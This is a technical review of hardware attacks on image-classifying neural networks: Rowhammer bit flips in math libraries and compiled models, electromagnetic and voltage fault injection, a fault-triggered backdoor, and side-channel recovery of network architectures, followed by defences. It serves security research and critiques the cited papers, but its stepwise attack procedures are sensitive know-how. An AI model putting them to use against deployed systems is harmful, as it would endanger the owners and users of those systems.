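Software can carry out nearly all of a CNN's arithmetic as matrix multiplication. For LeNet's first convolution, a 6×25 matrix holds the weights of the six kernels, and a 25×784 matrix holds the pixels under the kernel at each position. Their product is the 6×784 feature map before the biases are added. The first fully connected layer multiplies a 120×400 matrix by a column of 400 numbers. One library routine can do both multiplications, so a fault in that routine affects almost every layer of any network that uses it.

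FrameFlip targets conditional jumps, the instructions that send a program down one of two paths depending on a test. On common PC and server processors, a jump and its opposite often differ by one bit. Flipping that bit makes the program take the wrong path but leaves a valid instruction, so a crash is less likely.

To find a harmful jump, Li and colleagues reversed the jumps in the multiplication routine one at a time, ran a network with each altered version and measured its accuracy. They rejected any change that caused warnings or crashes. The search took tens of minutes. It requires a network and labelled images, but the attacker can use their own, because reversing the same jumps also damages other networks. They compared 116 jumps on ten combinations of network and dataset, and found nine jumps whose reversal removed at least 88% of the original accuracy in all ten.

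| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 71.59% | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| Traffic signs | VGG-16 | 92.36% | 0.71% | 2.33% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-34 | 95.14% | 0.71% | 2.33% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-50 | 94.67% | 1.19% | 2.33% |
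| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 92.48% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 93.44% | 9.47% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 93.58% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| Clothing (FMNIST) | LeNet | 88.91% | 6.53% | 10.00% |

Most of the corrupted networks probably gave the same answer to every image. On CIFAR-10, this gives an accuracy of exactly 10%. On the traffic-sign test set of 12,630 images, accuracies of 0.71% and 1.19% correspond to 90 and 150 correct answers, which match the sizes of some of its classes. The ImageNet results are harder to explain, because a constant answer would still be right for 50 of the 50,000 test images, or 0.1%. Li and colleagues attribute the 0.00% to the flip changing the program in the same way every time, but that alone would not lower accuracy below 0.1%.

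### What FrameFlip's attacker has to know

Li and colleagues call FrameFlip a black-box attack, and it is one with respect to the network. Abumandour and colleagues list it as needing no architecture, weights or test set. But the attacker must know which machine-learning framework the victim uses. Li and colleagues reason that this is enough because the main frameworks all support OpenBLAS. A framework can support OpenBLAS but use another library, however, and they name Intel's MKL and Eigen as popular alternatives. The attacker also needs the same compiled version of the library as the victim, since the jump may be in a different place in another version.

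An attacker would also have to find out which multiplication routine the victim's network calls, because OpenBLAS has separate routines for 64-bit and 32-bit numbers. Li and colleagues name cblas_dgemm, which is for 64-bit numbers, but networks normally run in 32 bits or fewer. For 8-bit networks, Li and colleagues suggest a similar routine in another library, FBGEMM, but say only that they believe it would work.

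FrameFlip applies to networks that run on an ordinary processor under Linux or a similar system. The victim's program must load the library as a separate shared file, because the attacker could not find the right bit if the developer had built the library into the program. Li and colleagues did not explore attacks on graphics processors.

Where these conditions hold, retraining the network does not remove the fault, because the attack does not change the weights. The fault lasts until the machine restarts. It also corrupts any second network that the owner runs to check the first, if both use the affected library. Yao and colleagues demonstrated an attack on weights from end to end with DeepHammer in 2020, so Li and colleagues are less convincing when they write that nobody had done this for the earlier attacks on weights.

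### Compiled models

Some owners compile a trained network into a standalone program. The program's instructions contain the architecture, while the weights remain data that the instructions read. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) flip bits in the instructions. Their attacker knows the architecture but has neither the weights nor the training data, and can submit ordinary inputs to the victim.

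The attacker prepares on a separate machine:

1. Train ten networks with the victim's architecture, each on its own set of random-noise images with random labels, and compile them.
2. Flip bits of the code and find those that reduce a network to random guessing without crashing it. If *V<sub>i</sub>* is the set of such bits in network *i*, keep only the bits in *V*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *V*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *V*<sub>10</sub>, which are harmful in all ten.
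3. Use Rowhammer to flip one of these bits in the victim's program, and query the victim to see if it worked. If it did not, try another.

Training on the noise images gives the weights some of the structure that all trained weights have, even though the images have no meaning. Untrained random weights would be a poorer guide, because a network that treats all its inputs alike may not be sensitive to the same faults as a trained one.

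Chen and colleagues call the shared bits "superbits". To measure how common superbits are, they trained each architecture on three real datasets (CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) and looked for bits that were vulnerable in all three versions.

| Architecture | Vulnerable bits in the CIFAR-10 version | Also vulnerable in both other versions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8,091 | 4,334 | 54% |
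| GoogLeNet | 23,136 | 12,422 | 54% |
| DenseNet121 | 35,109 | 18,349 | 52% |
| ResNet-50, quantized | 15,846 | 7,579 | 48% |
| GoogLeNet, quantized | 11,588 | 1,994 | 17% |
| DenseNet121, quantized | 13,944 | 6,517 | 47% |

The three versions of the ResNet-50 program share 4,334 vulnerable bits, too many to be explained by chance. About 3% of the code bits in each version are vulnerable, so if their locations were unrelated, the three versions would share only about eight.

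Some faults would ruin almost any network. In one case that Chen and colleagues examined, a flipped bit made every thread of the program skip its share of a layer's calculation. In another, the program wrote its results two bytes away from the correct position, so the next step read scrambled numbers, some as large as 100 million. Neither fault depends much on the weights. Quantization offers little protection because the flipped bits are not in the weights.

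With ten noise-trained networks, about 70% of the chosen bits were also vulnerable in the victim, compared with about 2% of bits chosen at random. Preparation took an average of 41.4 hours per program, but the attacker can reuse the results against any network with the same compiled code.

Chen and colleagues then attacked nine programs on a computer with DDR4 memory, five times each. All nine fell to or near random guessing after an average of 1.4 bit flips, without crashing. The first flip was enough in 71.1% of the runs, as expected if 70% of the chosen bits work. The quantized programs took 1.4 to 1.6 flips. All the datasets had ten classes, so the results do not cover larger tasks such as ImageNet.

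The paper's summary of what the attacker knows leaves out the compiler, but the attacker needs the same compiler and settings as the victim to produce the same code. When Chen and colleagues turned off one group of optimizations, the code for ResNet-50 grew from 311,808 bits to 809,744, so a list of bit positions for one version would be useless for the other. They acknowledge that an owner could scramble the code during compilation to stop attackers from making matching copies. *BitShield* later offered the first defence designed for compiled models.

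Chen and colleagues also believe they were the first to report that a single bit flip can destroy a network. Hong and colleagues had already found such flips in the weights of all 19 floating-point networks they tested, so the claim can be true only for flips in code or for quantized networks.

A flipped code bit often makes the network put most inputs in one class, and Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this to choose which wrong answer the network gives. An attacker who knows only the architecture, and not the weights, can expect to break the network but would find it difficult to choose the answer, because the class can differ between versions of the same architecture. In the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-50, the largest group of vulnerable bits led to class 2, while in the MNIST version most led to class 1.

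### Pulses aimed at small devices

On a microcontroller, a small chip for devices such as sensors, the network is often part of the firmware, so one stored image contains both the code and the weights. Attackers can get close to such devices. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, some of which required little or no knowledge of the network. Bhasin and Picek fired electromagnetic pulses at Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a small accelerator, without inside knowledge, and 21% of the pulses succeeded. Fukuda and colleagues disturbed a chip's clock so that the chip skipped most of the final step, which turns class scores into probabilities. Every input then came out as class 0. This attack requires no knowledge of the weights, but the attacker cannot choose which class the network outputs.

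Breier and colleagues did not alter their networks beforehand, and their attacker does not need to know the architecture or weights. Their pulse hit only one 4 MB segment of the weights at a time, and they ran the resulting network on a separate graphics processor. The experiment therefore measures how well stored weights withstand a pulse, but it does not demonstrate an attack on a device in use.

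The 8-bit VGG-11 had an accuracy of around 70% after a pulse, the best result in the study, but only when the pulse hit the middle of the network. The table shows the accuracy after a pulse hit the first, a middle or the last segment. Before the attack, accuracy was between 67% and 76%.

| Network and number format | Segments | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 3 | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
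| ResNet-34, 8-bit integer | 6 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 7 | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit integer | 4 | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 32 | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 16 | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating-point | 64 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating-point | 127 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |

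Using 8-bit weights did not protect the ResNets. A hundred random bit flips hardly affect networks with such weights, but a pulse that corrupts 7.5% of a 4 MB segment flips about 2.5 million bits.

VGG-11 withstands a pulse to its middle segments because one fully connected layer takes up about 98 MB of its 8-bit weights, and Breier and colleagues estimate that a pulse changes only about 0.6% of that layer. The first segment can hold five of the network's eight convolutions and most of a sixth. An attacker who hits a random segment of the 8-bit VGG-11 has only about a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the first or last one. Knowing where the early layers are in memory would help an attacker a great deal against VGG-11 but hardly at all against ResNet-18.

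Breier and colleagues also conclude that the later layers of these networks are more resilient. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the weights were divided into 4 MB blocks and the last segment contains only the remainder. In the 8-bit ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, the pulse had less than 1 MB of weights to hit in that segment. ResNet-18's last segment contains many more weights, and hitting it cut accuracy to 6.37%.

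The floating-point networks failed partly because about 1.3% of the 32-bit weights in each segment turned into NaN ("not a number"), which marks an invalid result and doesn't exist in integer formats. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the error spreads through later layers.

### Backdoors that wait for a fault

LATCH, an attack by Hommes and colleagues, gives the attacker far more control but requires far more knowledge. The attacker tampers with the network before the owner installs it. The network then behaves normally until a physical fault puts a particular value into a feature map, which makes it output a class the attacker chose. Unlike HAMLOCK, LATCH needs neither a Trojan in the chip nor a mark in the image.

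An attacker who controls the training data can plant the backdoor by training the network to associate the unusual value with the chosen class. Another way is to edit the finished network's weights directly, which requires the architecture and weights but no data. To edit a digit-reading network, Hommes and colleagues picked one value in the second convolution's feature map that is normally zero. They changed weights in three later layers so that a value of 127 there, the largest in the 8-bit format, would greatly raise the score of the chosen class. The edited network still had 97.4% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for the version with the backdoor trained in.

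The attacker must also know the hardware and own a copy of it, to find out which pulse at which moment produces the right value. Hommes and colleagues tested the attack on microcontrollers with a common processor, the ARM Cortex-M4, using an electromagnetic pulse or a brief drop in the supply voltage. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended fault.

| Network and place of the fault | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage drop |
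|---|---|---|
| Digits, one pixel of the image | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| Digits, first convolution | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Digits, second convolution | 17.8% | 100% |
| Digits, one instruction in the second convolution | 13.0% | Not given |
| CIFAR-10, second convolution | 5.8% | 100% |

Whenever the fault succeeded, the network gave the chosen answer. The same kind of fault did not noticeably affect a network without the backdoor.

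An attacker who misses can try again, and in the 13% case the first success took a median of six attempts. But each attempt affects only one run of the network. If the attacker needs a car to misread a particular stop sign, success after six images may come too late. The voltage method looks much more reliable, though its test board ran at less than a quarter of the other board's clock speed, which probably made the timing easier.

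In both set-ups, Hommes and colleagues also had the board send a signal when the relevant operation began, which a real attacker would lack. The researchers say that an attacker could work out the timing from a side channel instead, but they measured the success rates using the signal.

Their best evidence that the attack is stealthy comes from testing it against four methods of detecting backdoors, most of which look for a suspicious pattern in the input. All four found the backdoor in the digit-reading network when a pixel activated it, but only one did when the second convolution's feature map activated it. On CIFAR-10, three methods found the backdoor activated by a pixel, and none found the one activated by the feature map. Hiding the network from outsiders would not stop this attack if the attacker is the supplier or someone else who handles the network before delivery.

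### What "firmware attack" means

None of these attacks replaces the firmware of an AI accelerator. Documented attacks of that kind are hard to find, though some may exist. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a design for protecting models on one family of accelerators, describes firmware that sets up the chip's memory manager, task scheduler and computing cores. An attacker who controlled this firmware could presumably read the network from the chip and change any result, without knowing anything about the network beforehand.

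Replacing the firmware should be difficult, however, because the chip checks at start-up that the manufacturer has signed the firmware and rejects an unsigned image. This protects against outsiders but not against a dishonest manufacturer. The check also cannot detect a fault that occurs while the firmware is running.

Papers use "hardware attack" and "firmware attack" loosely. Odetola and Hasan, for instance, treat the two as one group when they introduce *SoWaF*. Li and colleagues call FrameFlip a hardware-based attack because a weakness in the memory causes the fault, although it corrupts ordinary software. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) stretches the idea of a hardware attack further. Its attacker uses malware or a Trojan to add noise that works across many images to each image before the network receives it. The network and its arithmetic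 remain correct. The paper calls this the first attack on an accelerator to need little or no knowledge of the network, but the Memory Trojan had met that description two years earlier.

It is clearer to state separately how the attacker causes the change and what changes.

| Attack | Cause | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrameFlip | Rowhammer | A shared library in main memory | Until the machine restarts |
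| Chen and colleagues | Rowhammer | The network's compiled code in main memory | Until the program reloads |
| Breier and colleagues | Electromagnetic pulse | Stored weights | Until the device reloads the weights |
| LATCH | Electromagnetic pulse or voltage drop | One value in the image or a feature map | One run of the network |
| Universal noise | Malware or a Trojan | The input image | While the malware or Trojan is active |

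Of these five, only LATCH requires the attacker to know or control the weights. The attacker needs them to plant the backdoor but not to cause the fault. The attack by Chen and colleagues requires knowledge of the architecture, which an owner may try to keep secret.

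## Recovering a hidden architecture through side channels

CoarseHammer and the attack by Chen and colleagues on compiled programs both start from a known architecture. If the owner has not published it, an attacker could try to infer it from the network's answers, but this is slow. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) cites a search that took 40 days of GPU time to find a seven-layer network, even though the searchers already knew the number and types of the layers. Watching the hardware while the network runs is much quicker.

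An attacker may want a network's architecture, some of its weights or all of them, and each is usually harder to get than the one before. Most research has focused on the architecture. In *SoK: Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware*, Potluri and Koushanfar (2024) found that 81% of the attacks and defences they reviewed concerned architectures and 19% parameters.

### What an observer can see

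A CNN usually runs one layer at a time, and a layer's size largely determines how much data it moves and how much arithmetic it does. The hardware's activity therefore falls into stretches that correspond to layers, and each type of layer tends to have its own pattern.

Memory traffic reveals the architecture most directly. An attacker with a probe on the wires between a chip and its memory can count how much each layer reads and writes. Even if the data is encrypted, the addresses remain visible and show how the layers connect. If a layer reads from an address where an earlier layer wrote, it takes that layer's feature map as input. Weights are easy to tell apart from feature maps because the network reads weights but never overwrites them.

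Cache timing requires a program on the victim's processor instead of a probe. The cache is a small, fast memory that programs share. An attacker can tell which parts of a mathematics library the victim has just used by timing accesses to the cache. Potluri and Koushanfar describe an attack called Cache Telepathy, which uses these timings to work out the sizes of the matrices the victim multiplies, and from those sizes the layers. In LeNet's first convolution, the matrices are 6×25 and 25×784. An attacker could conclude from these numbers that the layer has six kernels of 25 weights, probably 5×5, and a 28×28 output. This method suits a Rowhammer attacker, who already has a program on the same machine.

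Power and electromagnetic signals reveal the architecture less directly. A busy circuit draws more current than an idle one, and changes in current produce electromagnetic signals. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia and Xiao (2021) placed a $3 sensor on the power cable of a graphics processor (GPU) and recovered the network's layers and their settings. DeepTheft, another attack in Potluri and Koushanfar's survey, needs no sensor because it uses the processor's own power readings. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a more recent survey, concludes that GPUs and FPGAs still leak information through these signals despite current protections.

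### Narrowing down one layer

*Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) gives figures for the second convolutional layer in AlexNet. The attacker has already worked out the previous layer, and so knows that this one receives a 27×27 feature map with 96 channels. While the layer runs, the attacker counts 614,400 weights going in and 186,624 values coming out.

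Suppose the layer has *K* filters, each covering *R*×*R* positions in all 96 channels. Then

*R*² × 96 × *K* = 614,400, so *R*² × *K* = 6,400.

Ten pairs of whole numbers satisfy this, from 6,400 1×1 filters to one 80×80 filter. Each filter produces one channel of the output, so *K* must also divide 186,624. This rules out five pairs, including 400 4×4 filters, which would each have to produce 466.56 values.

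The other five pairs all give a square output. If the filter moves one position at a time and there are *P* rows of padding on each side, the output is 27 − *R* + 2*P* + 1 values wide, which gives the padding each pair would need:

| Filter size | Number of filters | Output per filter | Padding on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 256 | 27×27 | 2 |
| 10×10 | 64 | 54×54 | 18 |
| 20×20 | 16 | 108×108 | 50 |
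| 40×40 | 4 | 216×216 | 114 |
| 80×80 | 1 | 432×432 | 242 |

Padding wider than the filter makes no sense, because some outputs would then depend only on padding. Larger strides would need even more padding. That leaves 256 filters of size 5×5, which is correct.

The count of 614,400 comes from an accelerator that loads each weight once. Another design in the same study read 12,902,400 weights for the same layer because it loaded each weight 21 times, once for each block of the output. An attacker who did not know how the chip divides the work would start from the wrong number.

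### Exact recovery from inside the chip

Weerasena and Mishra attacked dataflow accelerators, chips whose many small arithmetic units pass data directly to one another. On six simulated designs, they recovered the exact architectures of LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2 in all ten runs. They got the same result on two small accelerators they built on an FPGA. An earlier attack, which used only execution times and traffic to main memory, had narrowed AlexNet down to 24 possible architectures.

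Weerasena and Mishra did better because their attacker also counts the reads and writes inside the chip in individual clock cycles. That takes microscopic probes, a hardware Trojan or compromised firmware with access to the chip's performance counters. In the FPGA experiments, they built two Trojans into the accelerator. Their attacker also knows the accelerator's design and the size of the input image. The method assumes that the accelerator uses only ReLU between layers and that pooling layers have no padding.

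An attacker in this position may not need the architecture. Someone who can put a Trojan on the wires that carry the weights could presumably copy the weights instead of counting them, or corrupt the computation directly. The result is more worrying for owners who encrypt their weights and assume that this also protects the layout. The experiments used networks that are mostly simple chains of layers, and did not include a ResNet. The method assumes that each layer's input is the previous layer's output, so it would need an extra step to handle ResNet's skip connections.

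### DeepSniffer and the value of a recovered architecture

A network's architecture is harder to recover from a GPU than from an accelerator because GPU software splits each layer into many short programs. One convolution can require more than ten of them, and a typical network runs between 65 and 1,500. An observer sees a long series of bursts and does not know where one layer ends and the next begins.

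Hu and colleagues addressed this with an attack that they republished in 2020 as DeepSniffer. They misidentified about 30% of bursts when they judged each one only by its duration and memory traffic. They then borrowed a method from speech recognition that uses the surrounding words to interpret an unclear one. Context also helps identify layers, because some sequences are more common than others. A convolution, for example, rarely leads straight into a fully connected layer. After training on randomly generated networks, DeepSniffer recovered the sequence of layers with an error rate of 2% for VGG-16, 6.8% for ResNet-152 and 13.2% for NASNet, an irregular network found by automated search.

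One experiment tested how much knowing the architecture helps an attacker fool a ResNet-18 with slightly altered images. The attacker trains substitute networks, alters images until the substitutes give a chosen wrong answer, and hopes the ResNet-18 makes the same mistake.

| Architecture of the substitutes | Success against the victim |
|---|---|
| A mixture of types | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
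| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Other members of the ResNet family | 43% |
| Architectures recovered by DeepSniffer | 75.9% |

The abstract compares 75.9% with the first three rows, the attacks "without network architecture knowledge". A fairer baseline is the 43% success rate that an attacker would have had without a side channel by guessing the right family, since ResNets are among the best-known CNNs. By that comparison, DeepSniffer added about 33 percentage points.

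Hu and colleagues also didn't carry out the physical part of the attack. They assumed an attacker with probes on the computer's internal connections, but collected the same kinds of data with Nvidia's profiling tool. When they added 30% random noise to the traffic volumes, the error rate rose from 8% to 16%, so imperfect probes might still be good enough.

DeepSniffer's reconstruction of ResNet-18 missed one normalization layer and added a ReLU that was not there. Such mistakes matter little for making altered images, which requires only a similar network. They could matter more to an attacker who uses the architecture to locate biases in memory, because a missing layer changes which arrays the software stores. They would matter even more to an attacker who relies on a list of harmful bits in compiled code. The 75.9% success rate for altered images therefore does not measure how well hardware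 attacks would work with a recovered architecture.

### Listening from another room

In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) attack a GPU without touching the computer. A GPU's clocks and voltage regulators constantly emit radio signals whose strength varies with the GPU's memory activity. Their system, ModelSpy, picks up these signals with equipment that fits in a backpack.

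ModelSpy was trained on 2,560 architectures and tested on 260 others, using five consumer GPUs. From one metre away, it assigned 97.6% of the signal to the right type of layer and correctly identified 94.0% of the layers' settings, such as filter sizes. On one GPU tested at greater distances, it labelled 86.7% of the signal correctly at five metres but only 42.3% at seven. A concrete wall made little difference.

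The 97.6% is a share of running time, so a long convolution counts for much more than a brief addition or normalization layer, and ModelSpy tended to misidentify the brief layers. Counted by layers, its reconstructions needed corrections equal to 14% of the true sequence on average, and 20% for ResNet-101. An attacker in a corridor would get a good approximation of a large network's architecture but would rarely identify every layer correctly.

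ModelSpy also must be trained on a system like the victim's. Its average accuracy fell to 70.5% when the training and test GPUs belonged to different generations. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on one software library and tested it on another, accuracy fell as low as 66.9%, though training on both libraries brought it back to at least 95%. An attacker can prepare for this by buying the right GPU and installing the right software. Batch size may be a bigger problem, because the victims in these tests processed at least 64 images at a time, and a camera that classifies one frame at a time would give off a much shorter signal.

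### From the architecture to the weights

To read a weight from a chip's power use, the attacker has to separate that weight's effect from everything else the chip is doing. This is feasible on a simple microcontroller that performs one multiplication at a time. The attacker feeds in known inputs, guesses a weight, and calculates the products it would give. If the measured power rises and falls with those products, the guess is probably right.

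Parallel hardware makes this signal noisier. Potluri and Koushanfar cite a chip like Google's TPU, which has a grid of 256×256 arithmetic units. All 65,536 work at once, and each adds noise to the readings of the others. An attacker can get around this by choosing inputs that are zero almost everywhere, so that only one unit has any real work to do. This requires control over the inputs, which an attacker who only listens does not have.

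A layer's size, by contrast, affects the chip's total activity, so parallel hardware hides it much less. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay measured the power and timing of NVDLA, an open-source Nvidia accelerator, while it ran LeNet. They recovered the layers' settings with more than 95% accuracy, although several units worked in parallel and an operating system ran in the background. LeNet is very small, and they had physical access to an FPGA board designed for such measurements. Even so, their result shows that Potluri and Koushanfar's statement that physical side channels are generally ineffective against highly parallel accelerators is too broad for architectures. The statement is more accurate for weights, which Horvath and colleagues extracted from Nvidia GPUs only slowly and with a probe inside the device.

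Partial recovery is more practical. *DeepSteal* uses Rowhammer to read some of the weight bits from shared memory, then trains a substitute network that agrees with them. The most significant bits are the most useful. If an attacker knows the top three bits of an 8-bit weight are 000, the weight must be between 0 and 31, so training chooses among 32 values instead of 256. Potluri and Koushanfar describe a laser attack on microcontrollers that works on this principle. With the top bits and as little as 8% of the training data, the attacker could train a substitute with nearly the same accuracy as the original.

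Such a substitute is good enough for copying a product or preparing altered images. It may not be good enough for DeepHammer's bit search, which calculates gradients from the victim's own weights, because two networks can produce nearly the same outputs and still be sensitive to different bit flips. This concern does not apply to B3FA because it does not use gradients.

The order of difficulty no longer applies when the attacker can read the data itself. Potluri and Koushanfar list the Hermes attack, which recovers both the architecture and the parameters from the traffic between a computer and its GPU. Another attack reads both from memory through the Meltdown processor flaw, though only for fully connected networks. In both cases the attacker reads the weights directly and needs the architecture mainly to interpret them.

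### Hidden answers and hidden last layers

In *SoWaF* and *FeSHI*, the designer cannot tell whether a Trojan changes the network's answers, but the finished hardware may reveal those answers. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) presents ScaAR, an attack that recovers the class of a network's input and output from electromagnetic signals. It worked on an FPGA board and a Raspberry Pi 3 B and does not require detailed knowledge of the victim's hardware or software.

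A designer who bought the finished product could use a method like ScaAR to check a Trojan, though many products already display their answers. ScaAR is more useful when the device acts on an answer without showing it. But it recovers only the class, not the scores that a search like Deep-Dup's relies on.

Potluri and Koushanfar describe an attack that recovers the weights and biases of a network's last hidden layer. The attacker uses electromagnetic pulses to reverse the signs of values inside the network, then works out the parameters from the effects. The attack applies to networks made by transfer learning, in which an owner adapts an existing network to a new task. The attacker has to be close enough to the device to inject faults, so a third-party designer could not do this from the design files alone.

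### Edge devices and borrowed architectures

Attackers who own a copy of the device can often skip side channels. *NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a debugger to record the numbers that enter and leave each operation while the network runs. A convolution turns a given input into the same output on any software or chip, so a separate machine-learning model can identify the operation from those numbers. If the device has an accelerator that the debugger cannot inspect, *NeuroScope* makes the software use the ordinary processor instead.

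NeuroScope attempted to reconstruct each test network 100 times. It recovered LeNet-5 exactly every time on both boards tested. It recovered ResNet-18 exactly 92 times on one board and 99 times on the other, and its only errors were confusing average pooling with max pooling, which picks the largest value in each block. Neither type of pooling has weights or biases. NeuroScope does not work if the owner has disabled debugging or if the software cannot run without its accelerator. *NeuroDeX* (2025) has the same goal but works from the compiled program, using a language model to help interpret the code.

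NeuroScope does not recover weights, although Wu and colleagues outline how it could. A debugger that can read feature maps from memory can usually read the weights too, but the attacker must still work out how the software has arranged them. If an attacker can open and debug the device, the secrecy of the architecture is probably the last obstacle to recovering the whole network.

Wu and colleagues also tried NeuroScope on a proprietary image classifier from a development kit for the NXP i.MX 8M Plus, a commercial chip. The reconstruction had 58 operations and matched MobileNet v2, a public architecture. They could not check the match against the original model, but tests with altered images supported it. Images altered using MobileNet v2 cut the classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 37.6%, while equally strong alterations made using ResNet-50 cut it to 49.9%. The MobileNet substitute started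 from published weights, so if the vendor's model did too, part of this difference may come from similar weights rather than the shared architecture.

One product isn't enough to show how many others reuse public designs. But when an owner has reused one, the attacker can pick the network from a list instead of reconstructing it. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) does this by using the electromagnetic signals of a small GPU to distinguish well-known CNNs. A match gives the attacker every layer and connection exactly, including details that would be hard to recover from a noisy signal. Sometimes a rough measurement would be enough. VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters, ResNet-50 about 26 million and ResNet-18 about 12 million, so an attacker could distinguish them by the amount of memory they occupy.

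Knowing a network's architecture family can be enough to fool it with altered images. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, images made with ModelSpy's reconstruction of ResNet-101 fooled the real network 56% of the time. Images made with an ordinary ResNet-34, which required no eavesdropping, fooled it at the same rate. A hardware attacker who relies on the sizes of stored arrays must know the architecture more precisely, because ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 have different layers.

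An unusual network can't be matched to a catalogue of known architectures, and it is harder to reconstruct. ModelSpy has trouble with settings that were missing from its training data, such as filters with an even width. DeepSniffer made the most mistakes on NASNet, though its error rate there was only 13.2%. Attackers can also add unusual layers to the training data once they know to look for them.

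## What defenders gain by hiding the network, and what else they need

An owner can respond to leaks by revealing less of the network or by making the leaked information useless. Both help against some attackers. But many published defences assume an attacker who knows the whole network, and some attackers who know much less can get around those defences.

### Concealing parts of the network

Keeping the first and last layers in-house hides the images and class scores from a third-party designer. That blocks Trojans that swap the input image or raise a chosen class's score. It does not block a Trojan like FeSHI, which is triggered by a rare value in a middle layer, though its designer cannot measure the damage or choose which wrong answer the network gives. Odetola and colleagues do not measure the burden this arrangement puts on the owner. Even when the two layers are small, as in LeNet,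 the owner needs hardware designers to build them, and may have outsourced the work because it lacked such designers.

Dividing the middle layers among several suppliers also keeps each supplier from seeing the others' layers. But FeSHI needs only one layer, and each added supplier raises the chance that at least one is dishonest. If each has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, that chance rises from 5% with one supplier to 19% with four. Splitting the network therefore makes a precise attack harder but may make a crude one more likely.

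Owners can also disguise the architecture while the network runs. Yan and colleagues cite two earlier defences that confuse side-channel attackers by adding operations that don't affect the answer. Their own defence, ObfusBFA, adds dummy layers that return their input unchanged and dummy neurons whose weights are all zero. An attacker who monitored the hardware would presumably recover a network with extra layers and the wrong widths. Yan and colleagues did not test this, because they designed ObfusBFA to stop bit flips. They report that it increased ResNet-20's running time by 6.6%.

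### Testing what a supplier delivers

Odetola and colleagues suggest two countermeasures to FeSHI but test neither. One is to run the finished circuit on inputs that produce rare values. The owner has the whole network and all the data, so they can look for images that produce extreme feature maps.

Even ordinary images would help if there were enough of them. If the circuit gives correct outputs for 10,000 images the supplier has never seen, any Trojan in it very probably activates on fewer than 0.03% of images, so it can barely affect accuracy. This reasoning does not cover a Trojan that activates only on one special input, like the one Clements and Lao designed.

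Against FeSHI's dynamic version, which switches between five ranges, the owner just needs more test inputs. If every test input has a value in one of the five ranges and the circuit selects each range equally often, 14 inputs have a 96% chance of activating the Trojan at least once.

The second proposal is to give the supplier verification data unrelated to the network's real inputs. A correct circuit computes the right output for any input, so the data need not be real images. The supplier would then choose a range that is rare in the unrelated data. In real use, values in that range might never occur, or might occur so often that the owner would notice the errors immediately.

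This argument is sensible, but a supplier may have other ways to learn what real feature maps look like. In many larger CNNs, the batch-normalization statistics that ZeBRA uses would reveal this. An owner could remove most of this information by merging the normalization into the convolutions before sending them out. Unrelated data may also make the work harder for an honest supplier, who needs to know the range of real values to decide how many bits the circuit should use for each number.

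### Checking the bits that a gradient search would choose

Several defences against bit flips save time and memory by protecting only part of the network. Their designers chose which part to protect by assuming the attacker would use a gradient search.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, ran the search 100 times on each of two 8-bit networks, with ten flips per run. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 were in the top bit of a weight, as were 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18. Their defence therefore concentrates on top bits. It divides the weights into groups, adds up each group to get a total *M*, and stores two bits:

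*S*<sub>A</sub> = ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2 and *S*<sub>B</sub> = ⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2.

Flipping one top bit changes *M* by 128, which always changes *S*<sub>B</sub>. Two such flips in the same direction change *M* by 256, which changes *S*<sub>A</sub> but not *S*<sub>B</sub>. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out. To make this cancellation harder to exploit, RADAR forms each group from weights that are far apart and uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before adding them.

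RADAR detected about 96% of bit flips in ResNet-18. It then set every weight in the affected groups to zero, which raised accuracy from 0.18% to between 61% and 66%, depending on group size, compared with 69.8% before the attack. The abstract reports a recovery to above 69%, but the detailed results do not support this. With groups of 512 weights, the defence took 5.6 KB of storage and added 1.8% to the running time. A standard checksum that covers every bit took 36.4 KB and added 9.7%.

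An attacker who knows about RADAR can flip the second-highest bits instead of the highest. On ResNet-20, it took about 30 of these flips to do as much damage as 10 flips of the highest bits. Li and colleagues say that storing a third bit per group would catch the second-highest-bit flips.

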